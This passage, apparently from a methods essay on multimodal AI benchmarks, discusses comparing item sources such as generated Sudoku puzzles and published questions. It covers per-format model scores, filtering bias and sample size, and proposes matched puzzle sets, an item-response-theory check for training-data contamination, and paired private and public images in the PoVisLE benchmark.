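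The paper breaks down scores by type of reasoning, ability, answer format and difficulty, but not by source. The closest substitute for source is answer format. About a tenth of the items are "rule-based" puzzles such as Sudoku, where a program checks whether the answer obeys the rules. Programs probably generated most of these puzzles. The table shows scores for some early 2025 models, which newer models have since overtaken.

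| Model | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Rule-based puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 54.7% | 58.9% | 71.3% |
| Seed1.5-VL, with extended reasoning | 56.5% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Seed1.5-VL, without it | 51.8% | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 21.1% | 7.0% |

The puzzles were the easiest format for o4-mini and by far the hardest for GPT-4o. This may be because extended reasoning helps more on puzzles. In the two rows for Seed1.5-VL, it added only 5 points on the multiple-choice questions but more than tripled the score on the puzzles. A Sudoku grid takes many small steps, and one mistake ruins the answer, so a model that can check its work has a large advantage.

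A breakdown by source might therefore rank the sources differently for different models. Yuan and colleagues might have concluded that generated puzzles are harder than textbook questions if they had tested only GPT-4o, and the opposite if they had tested only o4-mini. Neither conclusion would be safe, because the sources also differ in format and task.

Adding source labels to the final 1,188 questions would help, but wouldn't be enough to compare the sources fairly. Yuan and colleagues had already removed questions that were too easy, needed specialist knowledge or required only a look at the picture. As with MERRIN, this filtering could hide a difference in difficulty between sources. A fair comparison would include the roughly 4,000 candidates, or at least report how many from each source failed each check.

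Sample size also limits the comparison. If models score around 50%, the difference in accuracy between the 180 questions from older benchmarks and the 1,008 others has a standard error of about 4 points. A difference of less than 8 points could easily be due to chance, and differences between the smaller sources would be even harder to detect.

### Matching the task and changing the source

Sudoku would allow a much cleaner comparison. Researchers could take puzzles from a practice book, generate new ones with the same grid size and number of filled squares, and use a solving program to confirm that both sets need about the same number of steps. The models would get both sets in the same format and layout. The main remaining difference would be that the book's puzzles had already been published, so higher scores on them would be a sign of memorisation.

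For questions that can't be matched so closely, item response theory offers a weaker check. Researchers could fit the model to all the items and add a term for newer models answering published ones:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[a_j(\theta_i-b_j)+\delta\,n_i\,s_j]}}.$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if model $i$'s training ended after the published items came out, and $s_j$ is 1 if item $j$ is a published item. Both are otherwise 0. A positive $\delta$ would mean that newer models do better on published items than their general ability predicts. Exam researchers use similar checks to find questions that favour one group of candidates over another of equal ability. $\delta$ could be positive even if no model trained on these items, for example if newer models improved most at the school subjects that textbooks cover.

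Source labels can also apply to pictures alone, as in PoVisLE, a benchmark about Polish language and culture (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026, *Jako Tako or Fluent?*). Annotators wrote all 2,366 questions by hand. Of the 1,117 pictures, 28.74% come from the annotators' private collections and 70.28% from Wikimedia Commons, a public image library that is likely to be in many models' training data.

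The labels let researchers compare scores on private and public pictures. But annotators chose their own photos, while much of the Wikimedia set came from categories the team assigned them. If the private photos show more food and street signs, and the public ones more castles, a difference in scores could come from what the pictures show rather than from whether they are private or public.

Kołos and colleagues could fix this with a procedure they already used. When one picture had several questions, they searched Wikimedia for similar pictures and had annotators choose replacements that kept the question and answer valid. Doing the same for the private photos would give pairs with the same question and answer and nearly the same subject, in which only one picture had ever been public.
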